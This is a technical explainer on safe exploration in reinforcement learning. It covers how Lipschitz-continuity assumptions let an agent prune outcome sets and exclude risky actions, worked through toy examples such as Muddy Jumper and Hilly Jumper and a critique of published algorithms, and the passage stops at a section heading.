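# Ruling out unsafe actions with Lipschitz bounds when the dynamics are uncertain

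## What it means to rule out a transition

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn about its environment by acting in it when some mistakes are too serious to make even once. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent usually learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action and, if it turns out badly, avoids it from then on. This is fine in a video game, but a quadrotor that crashes or a planetary rover that slides into a crater may get no second attempt. The agent therefore has to judge an action before taking it, using only what it has learned from other actions.

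One family of methods makes this judgement by assuming that similar actions in similar situations have similar results. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the results can differ for a given difference in action and situation, so each result the agent has observed limits where nearby untried actions can lead. The agent may take an untried action only if every outcome within those limits is harmless. Many of the ways these methods can fail depend on the value of the constant.

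### States, actions and outcome sets

A state, written $x$, describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action, written $u$, is what the agent does there. In the quadrotor example that Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, use, the state is a list of numbers (pitch, yaw, roll, velocities, height above the ground) and the action is a set of rotor speeds that the machine holds for a short fixed interval. At the end of the interval the quadrotor is in a new state,

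$$x' = f(x, u).$$

The true dynamics are a deterministic function $f$ that the agent does not know. Deterministic means that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A state-action pair $(x, u)$ consists of a state and an action, and a transition $(x, u, x')$ also includes the next state. Every time the agent acts, it learns one value of $f$.

For a state-action pair it has not tried, the agent keeps an outcome set, which contains all the next states it still considers possible. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, call a map from every state-action pair to its outcome set an uncertain model. An uncertain model is well-calibrated if each outcome set contains the true next state. The safety argument depends on this property, because it guarantees that if every state in the set is safe,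 the true next state is safe too. Outcome sets don't include probabilities. A next state that the designer thinks very unlikely counts as much as the most likely one, because the aim is to have no violations.

A candidate model is any function that fits the data and the assumptions, and so could be the true dynamics. The outcome set of $(x, u)$ is the set of next states that the candidate models give for that pair. If candidates only have to match the observed transitions, they can take any value at an untried pair, so the outcome set there is the whole state space.

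### Why the agent needs a safe start and some continuity

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent that knows nothing must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because a world with the two outcomes swapped looks exactly the same until the agent has acted, when the result is already permanent.

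Researchers avoid this problem by making assumptions. Plaut and colleagues describe three options: assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for outside help, which is the option they choose. Methods built on Lipschitz bounds mostly rely on prior knowledge, starting with an initial safe set, a collection of states that the agent knows to be safe before it begins. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that nothing would constrain the agent's first action without such a set. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call the task "hopeless" unless the agent starts somewhere safe.

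Besides a list of safe states, the agent needs actions it can take in them. Bıyık and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a sequence of actions leading from any state in the initial set to any other. Turchetta and colleagues, who make a similar assumption, note that even a single state satisfies it if some action leads from that state back to itself. A quadrotor that can hover roughly meets this condition.

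The initial safe set protects the agent where it already is, but the agent needs a second kind of assumption to go anywhere new. Yang and colleagues argue for this using feasible zones. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that meet the constraints and whose possible outcomes are all states with a pair in the set, so an agent inside the zone can always find a next action that is also inside it. Suppose the agent has already found the largest feasible zone that its outcome sets allow. If it adds more pairs, at least one of them will have a possible outcome outside the enlarged zone. The zone can therefore grow only if the agent rules out such an outcome. But that outcome belongs to a pair outside the original zone, and the agent collects data only inside it.

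So the agent must be able to use data from inside the zone to learn about pairs outside it. If $f$ could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring pairs, learning every value of $f$ inside the zone would not shrink the outcome sets outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that expansion requires a smaller outcome set at some pair outside the zone, and conclude that the dynamics must have "some form of continuity". This conclusion is less precise than the proof, because Lipschitz continuity is sufficient but so are other assumptions that let the agent infer something about untried pairs from tried ones. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use probabilistic beliefs in which different parts of the environment are correlated, and also consider it critical that the agent can learn about a pair before visiting it.

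### Lipschitz continuity

The dynamics are Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$ such that, for any two state-action pairs,

$$d\big(f(x_1,u_1),\, f(x_2,u_2)\big) \;\le\; L\, d\big((x_1,u_1),(x_2,u_2)\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance, usually the ordinary straight-line one. Two next states are never further apart than $L$ times the distance between the pairs that produced them. When states are single numbers and the action is fixed, this means that no line joining two points on the graph of $f$ is steeper than $L$.

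If some $L$ satisfies the inequality, every larger number does too. The smallest $L$ that works is the system's true constant, $L_f$. The double integrator, a point moving along a line, is a standard test case. Its state is position and velocity. At each step, the velocity adds to the position and the action adds to the velocity. Yang and colleagues give its true constant as 1.73, or $\sqrt{3}$, so two state-action pairs one unit apart lead to next states at most 1.73 apart.

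Many functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. A ball that just clears a wall and one that just clips it can start from arbitrarily close states and end far apart, so no finite $L$ bounds the difference. A function whose slope keeps growing has a constant on any bounded region but none overall. Assuming a finite constant is mild for much of robotics, but wrong wherever contact or breakage makes the outcome change discontinuously.

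Putting states and actions into one distance can be awkward, since it means comparing metres with rotor speeds. Bıyık and colleagues use two constants instead:

$$d\big(f(x_1,u),\, f(x_2,u)\big) \le L_x\, d(x_1,x_2), \qquad d\big(f(x,u_1),\, f(x,u_2)\big) \le L_u\, d(u_1,u_2).$$

The first inequality is about taking the same action from two states, the second about taking two actions from the same state. To compare pairs that differ in both respects, go through the intermediate pair $(x_2, u_1)$. Changing the state first moves the next state by at most $L_x\, d(x_1,x_2)$, and changing the action afterwards moves it by at most $L_u\, d(u_1,u_2)$, so by the triangle inequality

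$$d\big(f(x_1,u_1),\, f(x_2,u_2)\big) \le L_x\, d(x_1,x_2) + L_u\, d(u_1,u_2).$$

Under either version, if the agent has seen $(x_1, u_1)$ lead to $x_1'$, the next state from an untried pair must lie in a ball centered at $x_1'$ whose radius is the right-hand side of the inequality. If the agent has seen several transitions, the next state must lie in the intersection of their balls.

Turchetta et al. and Murali et al. apply the same idea to a different unknown. They assume that the agent knows the dynamics perfectly but does not know how safe each state is, and that a safety score is Lipschitz with constant $L$. If the score at one state exceeds the required threshold by more than $L$ times the distance to a second state, the second state must also be above the threshold. The agent uses this bound to certify states as safe rather than to predict where its actions lead.

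### Pruning and exclusion

In this literature, "ruling out" can mean either pruning or exclusion. Pruning removes a next state from an outcome set because none of the candidate models of the environment allow it. Exclusion forbids the agent from taking an action in a given state because the outcome set for that state-action pair contains at least one state not known to be safe. Pruning more next states can therefore leave the agent with fewer reasons to exclude the action.

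In a small example, states are single numbers, and states above 1.6 are unsafe. The agent has one unfamiliar action, which takes it from state $x$ to state $f(x)$. It also has a familiar action that returns it to 0 from any state up to 1.6, so all those states count as safe. The agent knows two transitions for the unfamiliar action, $f(0) = 0.5$ and $f(2) = 2.1$. The second must come from prior knowledge, because the agent may not visit the unsafe state $x = 2$ to observe it. The agent is now at $x = 1$ and must determine whether it may use the unfamiliar action.

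Suppose $L = 1.2$. The point $x = 1$ is at distance 1 from $x = 0$, so the next state lies within 1.2 of 0.5, in $[-0.7, 1.7]$. It is also at distance 1 from $x = 2$, so the next state lies within 1.2 of 2.1, in $[0.9, 3.3]$. Together, these bounds leave $[0.9, 1.7]$. The agent can't prune any value in this interval, because straight lines joining the new point to the two known points give a candidate model with no slope steeper than 1.2. Since the interval contains states above 1.6, the agent excludes the action.

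With $L = 1$, the two intervals become $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and $[1.1, 3.1]$, and their overlap is $[1.1, 1.5]$. Every state in the overlap is safe, so the agent allows the action.

| | $L = 1.2$ | $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from $f(0) = 0.5$ | $[-0.7, 1.7]$ | $[-0.5, 1.5]$ |
| Limit from $f(2) = 2.1$ | $[0.9, 3.3]$ | $[1.1, 3.1]$ |
| Outcome set at $x = 1$ | $[0.9, 1.7]$ | $[1.1, 1.5]$ |
| Decision | exclude | allow |

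Although $f(2)$ ruled out many values, it affected neither decision because those values were low and therefore safe anyway. Each decision depends only on the upper end of the interval, which comes from $f(0)$.

Suppose the true outcome is 1.65. The agent with $L = 1$ has ruled out this outcome as impossible, so it takes the action and enters an unsafe state. It could not have detected the error from its data, because the slope between the two known points is $(2.1 - 0.5)/2 = 0.8$, which is consistent with $L = 1$. It learns that its constant was too small only after reaching 1.65, when it observes a slope of 1.15 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. A finite number of observed slopes can show that $L$ is too low but never that it is high enough, which is why estimating the constant from data requires care.

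An agent can wrongly prune an outcome and still end up safe. If the true outcome were 1.0, the agent with $L = 1$ would have wrongly pruned that too, but it would still have landed in a safe state. Yang and colleagues show more generally that the agent stays safe as long as the worst state left in the outcome set is at least as bad as the true next state. However, the agent cannot check this condition without knowing the true next state.

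The opposite error is much easier to correct. Suppose the true outcome is 1.3, so the agent with $L = 1.2$ has excluded a harmless action for now. It can still take the unfamiliar action from 0 to reach $x = 0.5$ and try it again there, where the same calculation gives the outcome set $[0.3, 1.1]$, which is entirely safe. If it observes $f(0.5) = 0.9$, the outcome set at $x = 1$ shrinks to $[0.9, 1.5]$ and the exclusion lifts. If the true outcome at $x = 1$ were instead 1.65, $f(0.5)$ would be at least 1.05, the upper end of the outcome set at $x = 1$ would stay at or above 1.65, and the agent would continue to exclude the action. Exclusions are therefore provisional, while prunings are permanent because more data can only reduce the number of candidate models.

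This is why the usual advice is to choose $L \ge L_f$. Bıyık and colleagues note that constants larger than necessary still satisfy their assumptions and only make exploration less efficient, but the loss can be severe. In the example, any $L$ above 2.2 makes the agent exclude the unfamiliar action at $x = 0.5$ as well, so it never takes the first step towards learning more. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect on the double integrator, where they measured how much of the largest feasible zone under the true dynamics their algorithm explored. It explored 100% with the exact constant of 1.73 and with 1.90, but only 1.08% with 2.00, an overestimate of about 16%. Their grid contains only whole-number states, so the exact location of the drop is probably an artifact of the grid spacing.

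### Two definitions of safety

The example assumed that the agent could get back from every state up to 1.6. In a real problem, working out which states the agent can get back from is a large part of the job, and the answer depends on which of two definitions of "safe" is used.

Under the first, a state is safe if the agent can return from it to somewhere it knows to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to skiers who avoid a valley that has no lift back up. Formally, they call a policy (a rule for choosing actions) safe at level $\delta$ if, whenever somebody recalls the agent, it can get home with probability at least $\delta$. Bıyık and colleagues adapt the idea to deterministic dynamics. They call a state safe if the known transitions and the Lipschitz assumption are enough for the agent to steer back into the initial safe set with certainty in finitely many steps. An action is safe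 if all its possible outcomes are safe states.

The word "confidently" matters because, for the agent to be safe, a return route has to exist and the agent has to know which one it is. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely environments. Each has a route home from a certain state, but the routes differ, and the agent cannot tell which environment it is in. It knows that it could get back but not how, so entering that state is a gamble.

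They also object to labelling individual state-action pairs safe or unsafe. When outcomes are random, a risk that is acceptable once may be unacceptable if the agent takes it repeatedly, so safety depends on the whole policy. This objection no longer applies if safety must be certain, because any pair with a possible unsafe outcome is then ruled out, however rarely the agent would use it.

In the second definition, the designer expresses the constraints as a function $h$ with $h(x) \le 0$ in every acceptable state, and a state is safe if the agent can keep $h \le 0$ forever from there. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses the term viability kernel for the set of all states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. An agent that leaves the kernel will fail within a finite time, though perhaps not immediately. A feasible zone is the counterpart for state-action pairs under uncertain dynamics.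 It must meet the constraints and keep every possible outcome inside.

The return definition is the stricter of the two, provided that the initial safe set and the route back to it meet the constraints. An agent that can return to that set can then stay there and satisfy the constraints forever. But an agent can also satisfy the constraints forever without being able to return, as a skier could who is stuck in a valley with shelter and plenty of food. The advantage of the return definition is that nobody has to describe the dangers in advance. A robot stuck in mud, for example, is in an unsafe state simply because it cannot leave. Turchetta and colleagues and Murali and colleagues both let the agent visit a state only if its safety score is high enough and a safe route leads back.

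Under either definition, checking that the next state looks acceptable is not enough. A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can take off 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is only 20 metres from the wall, it will crash, even though neither of its next two states is a collision if it decides what to do ten times a second. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls such states inevitable collision states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) similarly distinguishes the constraint set, whose states currently break no rule, from the smaller safe set, from which the agent can keep obeying the rules given the limits of its controls.

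Looking a few steps further ahead may not fix this. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car that plans five steps ahead in an emergency braking task and still reaches a state where no amount of braking can prevent a violation. A long enough horizon removes the problem, but the length needed depends on the system.

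The return definition has a similar difficulty. A rover that rolls down a bank onto flat ground is safe where it lands, and its next step may be safe too, but it is stuck if the bank is too steep to climb. Turchetta and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a state that meets the safety threshold and lies one step from the safe set, but may then have no safe action left.

The methods deal with this by requiring all of an action's possible outcomes to lie in the safe set, meaning the states from which the agent already knows how to stay safe or return to safety. The agent needs to check only one action at a time, because each state in the set has a known action whose outcomes are also in the set. In the one-dimensional example, the agent could use 1.6 as the threshold only because a known action led back to 0 from every state below it. If that action had worked only from states up to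 1.4, the agent would have had to exclude the unfamiliar action at $x = 1$ even with $L = 1$, although no state in the range of possible outcomes, $[1.1, 1.5]$, breaks the constraint.

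## Exploring with known Lipschitz constants and no model

### When the agent knows where its actions lead

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, is for an agent that knows the dynamics $f$ but not the safety score $g(x)$, which must never fall below a threshold $c$. For example, a rover that moves square by square across a map knows where a step north will take it but may not know whether the ground there is too steep. Because the agent knows $f$, every outcome set contains a single state, so there are no outcomes to prune and the agent only has to decide which actions to exclude.

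The agent takes noisy measurements of the score as it travels. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each state a predicted score and a margin of error, turns them into a lower bound $l(x')$ on the score at each state $x'$. With this bound in place of the true score, the Lipschitz test certifies a new state $x$ if some $x'$ in the current safe set satisfies

$$l(x') - L\, d(x, x') \ge c.$$

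The agent also needs a safe route there and back, which it can find by searching the map because $f$ is known. It then looks for expanders, which are safe states where a high enough measurement would certify a new state as safe, and measures the one with the most uncertain score. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits a state below the threshold and finds every state it could safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements.

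Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a patch of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a simulated rover that cannot climb slopes above 30°. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that didn't check whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, and one that ignored steepness drove over the rim of a crater. The run did not fully test the theorem, because they used a less cautious margin of error than it requires. They also used $L$ only to choose expanders, so the safety of each step depended only on the Gaussian process.

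Murali and colleagues keep the setting but replace the Gaussian process with an average of the measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$ of each state. Even with unlimited data this average can be wrong by $L\lambda$, because the score may vary that much across the neighbourhood, so they add $L\lambda$ to the margin of error. On a 40 by 40 grid of Mars terrain, exploration took 0.79 seconds, against 10.73 for an algorithm based on Gaussian processes. They also report 1,979 certified states against 674, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of safe cells on it. Their constant, $L = 0.08$, came from an earlier test on randomly generated grids, and they do not show that it holds for the Martian terrain. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) also relies on a known constant for an unknown constraint function, and uses it to enlarge the set of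 states that the agent can certify.

Bıyık and colleagues object to both premises of SafeMDP because a robot in a new environment may not know where its actions lead, and a suitable safety score is hard to write down for many robots. In their method, the robot learns $f$ by acting, and the return definition of safety requires no score.

### One ball for every transition

Let $T$ be the set of transitions the agent knows, both those it had at the start and those it has observed since. Write $B(z, \rho)$ for the ball of all states within distance $\rho$ of $z$. As before, the outcome set of a pair $(x,u)$ is the intersection of the balls that these transitions give:

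$$F(x,u) = \bigcap_{(x_i,\,u_i,\,x_i') \in T} B\big(x_i',\; L_x\, d(x_i, x) + L_u\, d(u_i, u)\big).$$

Each new transition adds a ball to the intersection for every pair. Most of these balls are too large to prune anything, because the transition came from a distant pair.

Muddy Jumper, the first of two environments that Bıyık and colleagues simulate, is simple enough to work through by hand. A robot at position $x$ on a line attempts a jump $u$ of up to 12 units in either direction. The ground is firm between $-3$ and $3$. Outside that stretch it becomes muddier and shortens the jumps, and from 9 outwards the robot cannot move at all:

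$$f(x,u) = x + u\,(1 - \psi(x)), \qquad \psi(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & |x| < 3 \\ (|x|-3)/6 & 3 \le |x| < 9 \\ 1 & |x| \ge 9. \end{cases}$$

Both constants follow from this equation. From a fixed position, attempting a jump one unit longer moves the landing point by $1 - \psi(x)$, which is at most 1, so $L_u = 1$. For a fixed jump, moving the starting point one unit to the right within the right-hand mud moves the landing point by $1 - u/6$. This reaches its maximum of 3 for a full jump back towards the centre, $u = -12$. The left-hand side is a mirror image, so $L_x = 3$.

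Suppose the robot knows that a jump of $-3$ from position 3 lands on 0, and wants to know what the same jump would do from position 4, in the mud, where it has never been. The two starting points are one unit apart, so the landing point is within 3 of 0, in $[-3, 3]$. All of that is firm ground, so the robot knows that it could get home from 4. (The jump would in fact land on 1.5.)

### How the safe set grows

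This reasoning gives a rule for enlarging any safe set $S$. Add every state that has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in $S$:

$$E(S) = S \cup \{\, x : F(x,u) \subseteq S \text{ for some } u \,\}.$$

The agent applies the rule repeatedly until the set reaches a fixed point, where the rule adds nothing more. In Muddy Jumper, suppose the robot also knows the mirror-image transition, a jump of $3$ from $-3$ to 0. If the safe set currently extends to $r$ on both sides, the robot can use the jump of $-3$ to certify every position $x$ with $3(x-3) \le r$, so the edge moves to $3 + r/3$. Starting from 3, the edge goes to 4, then 4.33, then 4.44, and approaches 4.5. The robot has extended the safe stretch by half without moving. It can't extend it further using what it knows about the firm ground, because from any position beyond 4.5 the outcome set of every jump is wider than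 the safe set.

Expansion preserves safety. Suppose the agent can get home from every state in $S$. The rule adds a state only if it has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in $S$. The agent can take that action without knowing which outcome will occur, see where it lands, and follow the route home from there. Each round of the rule adds at most one step to the route, so the route is always finite. More data can only shrink the sets of possible outcomes, so states never drop out of $S$ later.

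This guarantee is deterministic. The agent never enters a state from which it cannot return, provided that the constants are valid, the initial safe set is safe, the dynamics are deterministic and the agent observes its states exactly. Bıyık and colleagues note that one untried but safe action in each state of the initial set could replace the known routes within it, though this would be less efficient.

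### Choosing what to try next

The agent usually has many safe actions it has not tried, and Bıyık and colleagues want the safe set to grow as much as possible with each action. The agent learns nothing by repeating a known transition, because that transition's ball is already in every intersection. In each round of exploration, the agent therefore follows known transitions to some state $x$ and takes one untried action $u$ there.

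To compare the options, the agent estimates how much each would shrink its outcome sets. It goes through the states in $F(x,u)$ one at a time, supposes that the action leads there, adds the corresponding ball everywhere, and counts how many next states this would prune over all state-action pairs. The average of these counts is the expected reduction in uncertainty,

$$\Delta(x,u) = \frac{1}{|F(x,u)|} \sum_{z \in F(x,u)} \; \sum_{(y,v)} \Big( |F(y,v)| - |F_z(y,v)| \Big),$$

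where $F_z$ stands for the outcome sets after adding the supposed transition $(x,u,z)$. The agent chooses the pair with the largest

$$\frac{\Delta(x,u)}{n(x) + 1} \qquad \text{subject to } F(x,u) \subseteq S,$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of known actions it needs to reach $x$. A distant experiment has to teach it more to be worth the trip.

The average gives equal weight to all remaining outcomes, which is a guess about how likely they are. This guess affects only the order in which the agent tries safe actions, so a bad one wastes time but doesn't put the agent at risk. The agent also chooses greedily, planning only one untried action at a time.

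A more obvious measure would be the expected number of newly safe states, which Bıyık and colleagues used as one of their baselines. Its weakness is that it assigns no value to an action that rules out many outcomes without immediately certifying a new state as safe.

### The two simulations

In the second environment, Hilly Jumper, the robot makes jumps of at most 0.3 on uneven ground. The middle is flat, the ground on either side slopes back towards the middle as far as 5.2, and beyond that it falls away outwards. Where the slope pushes outwards harder than the robot can jump, the robot cannot return. On the right-hand side, with $t = x - 1.2$,

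$$f(x,u) = x + u - \frac{t}{16} + \frac{t^3}{256}.$$

Again $L_u = 1$. For a fixed jump, the slope of $f$ in $x$ is $1 - \frac{1}{16} + \frac{3t^2}{256}$, which grows without limit, so no $L_x$ is valid on the whole line. At 6.9, the end of the range that Bıyık and colleagues sampled, the slope is 1.32. Their choice of $L_x = 1.4$ is valid out to about 7.5, which is enough because the robot never uses a pair from further out.

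| | Muddy Jumper | Hilly Jumper |
|---|---|---|
| $L_x$, $L_u$ | 3, 1 | 1.4, 1 |
| Sampled states | 101, from $-10$ to 10 | 139, from $-6.9$ to 6.9 |
| Sampled actions | 121, from $-12$ to 12 | 7, from $-0.3$ to 0.3 |
| Initial safe set | $[-3, 3]$ | $[-1.2, 1.2]$ |
| Largest safe set on the samples | $[-8.8, 8.8]$ | $[-6.6, 6.6]$ |

The method was compared with three baselines. The first took random actions from the full range, the second took random actions from those known to be safe, and the third chose safe actions based on the expected growth of the safe set.

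In Muddy Jumper, fully random exploration reduced uncertainty quickly because it made huge jumps, but it ended in deep mud after a few actions. This was likely, since 32 of the 121 possible jumps from the starting point at 0 land at 9 or beyond. The other methods took only safe actions. Choosing actions by uncertainty reduction enlarged the safe set most efficiently. Choosing them by expected growth did well at first, then slowed so much that even random safe actions overtook it.

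In Hilly Jumper, random exploration did not crash, because its jumps were short and the slopes around the middle kept pushing the robot back. It even explored better than random safe actions, which also had to pass the safety check. Hilly Jumper is therefore a weak test of safety, since a robot can survive it without taking precautions.

This is a better test of how to choose actions. The baseline that chose by expected growth extended its safe set to $-6.2$ on the left and then stayed near that edge, leaving the right-hand edge at 1.7. Bıyık and colleagues let it run for 2,000 actions, and after the 220th it never left a strip 0.1 wide at the left-hand edge. When the robot lands on a state it has not visited before, it has a guaranteed way home but no exactly known transition out, so it can compare only the actions available in that state. Either one of these was expected to add a little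 growth at the edge, or none was and the baseline's fallback rule sent the robot towards the edge anyway. Uncertainty reduction again performed best, although no method reached the full safe set within 600 actions.

Both environments have one-dimensional states, and in both the researchers took the constants from equations that the robot is not supposed to know. This is a fair way to test the method with valid constants, but a robot in the field would have to get them another way.

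### Outcomes that fall between the samples

The proof covers a finite set of states. Every next state belongs to that set, so an agent that checks each state in an outcome set has checked every possible outcome. But the two simulated robots move on a continuous line, and their jumps often land between the sampled states.

This matters most at the edge of the safe set. In Hilly Jumper, the robot can return from 6.6 but not from 6.7, and the boundary is at about 6.68. If an action's outcome set is $[6.55, 6.69]$, the only sample in it is 6.6, which is safe, so checking only the samples would allow the action. But the robot could land on 6.69, where the slope would carry it away even if it jumped back with full force every time. A very narrow outcome set could fall between two samples and pass the check because it contains none.

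Bıyık and colleagues do not say whether their code compared whole intervals or only samples, but the place where the baseline stalled suggests, but does not prove, that it compared intervals. Suppose the robot is at $x$, on the right-hand edge of its safe set, and knows exactly where a full jump inwards would land. To certify the next sample, $x + 0.1$, it must allow for the landing point to differ by up to $1.4 \times 0.1 = 0.14$. If it checks whole intervals, the jump from $x$ must therefore take it at least 0.14 inwards. The jump takes it 0.147 inwards at 6.1 but only 0.124 at 6.2, so the safe set stops at 6.2. By symmetry, this matches where the baseline stalled on the left. A check of samples alone would require a jump of only 0.04 inwards, so the safe set could have grown to 6.6.

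If so, no method could have reached the full safe set in Hilly Jumper, however many actions it took. Bıyık and colleagues say that the sampling limits the result and that denser samples would help. By the same calculation, the grid in Muddy Jumper allows the robot to reach 8.8.

Comparing intervals still leaves a gap in the argument, because it assumes that the ground between two certified samples is safe. This is true in these environments, but the robot cannot verify it. A margin would close the gap. If a state lies within $\eta$ of a sample, the same action leads from both to next states at most $L_x \eta$ apart. So if the sample's outcome set still fits inside the safe set when widened by $L_x \eta$ on every side, all states within $\eta$ of the sample are safe too. With $\eta$ at half the sample spacing, the margin would be 0.07 in Hilly Jumper and 0.3 in Muddy Jumper. Bıyık and colleagues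 describe no such margin, so their guarantee is complete for finite state spaces but slightly incomplete for their own simulations.

### Two slips in the printed algorithm

Two lines of the paper's pseudocode need correcting. One is line 9 of the main algorithm, which updates the outcome sets after each new transition. It bases the new ball's radius on the distance from the state where the robot landed, but the radius should depend on the distance from the state where the robot took the action, as in the paper's definition of the outcome set.

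In Muddy Jumper this could be fatal. Suppose the robot jumps 7 units from $-3$ to 4, then considers a jump of 7.2 from there. The two starting points are 7 units apart, so the ball should have a radius of $3 \times 7 + 0.2 = 21.2$, which is too large to be useful. The printed line instead gives a distance of zero and a radius of 0.2. The robot would conclude that it must land in $[3.8, 4.2]$ and that the jump is safe, but it would actually land on 10, in mud it cannot leave.

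The other slip is in Algorithm 3, which chooses the next action. The optimization problem in the text requires every possible outcome to be safe, but the printed loop goes through all actions at every safe state without checking this. An agent that followed the loop literally would favor dangerous actions, because it can often learn a lot from actions with a wide range of possible outcomes.

Neither slip affects the proof, which uses the correct definitions. They probably did not affect the experiments either. The routine that computes the expected reduction measures distance from the right state, and Bıyık and colleagues report crashes only for random exploration.

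### What exploration costs

The method runs in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that, in their probabilistic formulation, restricting the agent to guaranteed safe policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always does it in polynomial time. The method can still be slow on a problem such as Muddy Jumper, which has $101 \times 121 = 12{,}221$ state-action pairs. To score one pair, the agent works out how each of the pair's possible outcomes would change the outcome sets of all the other pairs. Once most states are safe, this takes nearly 150 million updates before each action, multiplied by the number of possible outcomes per pair.

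Bıyık and colleagues say that Gaussian processes would compute faster, while Murali and colleagues replaced a Gaussian process because it was too slow. Both can be right, because the computation time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, whereas that of the ball method depends mainly on the number of state-action pairs.

That number grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. The quadrotor that Bıyık and colleagues use as an example has ten state variables (three angles, six velocities and a height), so at 101 samples for each, it would have about $10^{20}$ states. Several computers can share the computation, but they can't reduce the number of flights. The robot has to explore the boundary of the safe set by acting, and that boundary also grows exponentially. Each observed transition certifies only nearby states, because the agent assumes nothing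 about the shape of $f$ beyond a limit on its steepness. One way to need fewer flights is to start with a rough model of the whole environment and prune it, as Yang and colleagues do.

Bıyık and colleagues would also like to drop their assumptions that the dynamics are deterministic and that the Lipschitz constants are given. They say that dropping either one would mean losing the deterministic guarantee. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) handles unknown dynamics with random outcomes, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

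Muddy Jumper shows how badly learning the constants during exploration could fail. On firm ground $f(x,u) = x + u$, so every transition within the initial safe set is consistent with $L_x = 1$, and none shows that the true value is 3. With $L_x = 1$, if the safe set extends to $r$, the jump of $-3$ from position 3 certifies every position up to $3 + r$. The edge of the safe set therefore moves from 3 to 6, 9, 12 and so on without limit. Before its first jump, the robot would have classified the entire line as safe, including the mud it can never leave.

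## Pruning a rough prior model until nothing more can be removed

In Muddy Jumper, the only initial information about an untried jump is what the known jumps imply. Engineers usually know more about a machine. They may be unsure of a quadrotor's exact mass and drag, for example, but they can put a range on both, and those ranges limit where an action can lead. Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), a method by Yang and colleagues, starts with an uncertain prior model that gives every state-action pair a rough outcome set. It then uses new data and a Lipschitz constant $L$ to shrink these sets until it can make no more progress.

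The prior has to be well-calibrated. Yang and colleagues suggest building it by simulating the system over the plausible range of each physical parameter. If the physics isn't known well enough, they suggest fitting a statistical model to existing data and using its margin of error. That margin contains the true next state only with high probability, so the safety guarantee would become probabilistic too.

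SEE finds the largest feasible zone that the current outcome sets allow. The agent then tries every state-action pair in that zone and records where each one leads. SEE uses these records to prune outcome sets inside and outside the zone. Smaller outcome sets may allow a larger zone, so SEE repeats the cycle.

Pruning never adds a next state, and a zone that was feasible before pruning stays feasible afterwards, because the remaining outcomes of its pairs were already inside it. On a finite grid, the process therefore stops after finitely many rounds. At this end point, which Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, the zone is the largest that the uncertain model allows, and the model is the least uncertain one that data from the zone can give. The zone may still be smaller than the largest one under the true dynamics, because the outcome set of a pair outside it may contain a dangerous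 next state that would never occur, and the agent has no safe way to find that out.

### Finding the largest feasible zone

To find the zone, SEE computes how soon a constraint could be violated. Suppose the agent always picks the best action and the environment always picks the worst next state in the outcome set $F(x,u)$. Let $K(x,u)$ be the number of steps until the first violation, or infinity if there is none, and let $G(x,u) = \gamma^{K(x,u)}$ for a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Then $G$ is 1 if the state already violates a constraint, $\gamma$ if a violation is one step away, and 0 if the agent can avoid violations forever. The largest feasible zone consists of the pairs $(x,u)$ with $G = 0$.

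These values satisfy what Yang and colleagues call the risky Bellman equation,

$$G(x,u) = c(x) + \big(1-c(x)\big)\,\gamma \max_{x' \in F(x,u)} \; \min_{u'} \; G(x',u'),$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if $x$ violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The maximum stands for the worst next state, and the minimum for the agent's best reply to it. SEE solves the equation by starting with a guess for $G$ and applying the right-hand side over and over. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the guesses approach the only solution, whatever the starting point.

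The initial guess does matter for reading off the zone. If the guess is 1 everywhere, a safe pair has the value $\gamma^k$ after $k$ rounds, which is never 0. If the guess is 0 everywhere, a pair gets a positive value only once a violation turns out to be unavoidable from it. Which pairs a round marks as unsafe depends only on which states were already doomed, meaning that they violate a constraint or have no safe action left. Once a round adds no doomed state, later rounds therefore leave the zone unchanged, so on a finite grid the zone is exact after at most one more round than there are states.

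SEE starts with all pairs and removes the infeasible ones, whereas the method of Bıyık and colleagues grows a safe set from a known core. SEE can therefore find a feasible zone far from the states the designer had in mind, but finding the zone does not guarantee that the agent can reach it.

### Which transitions SEE can prune

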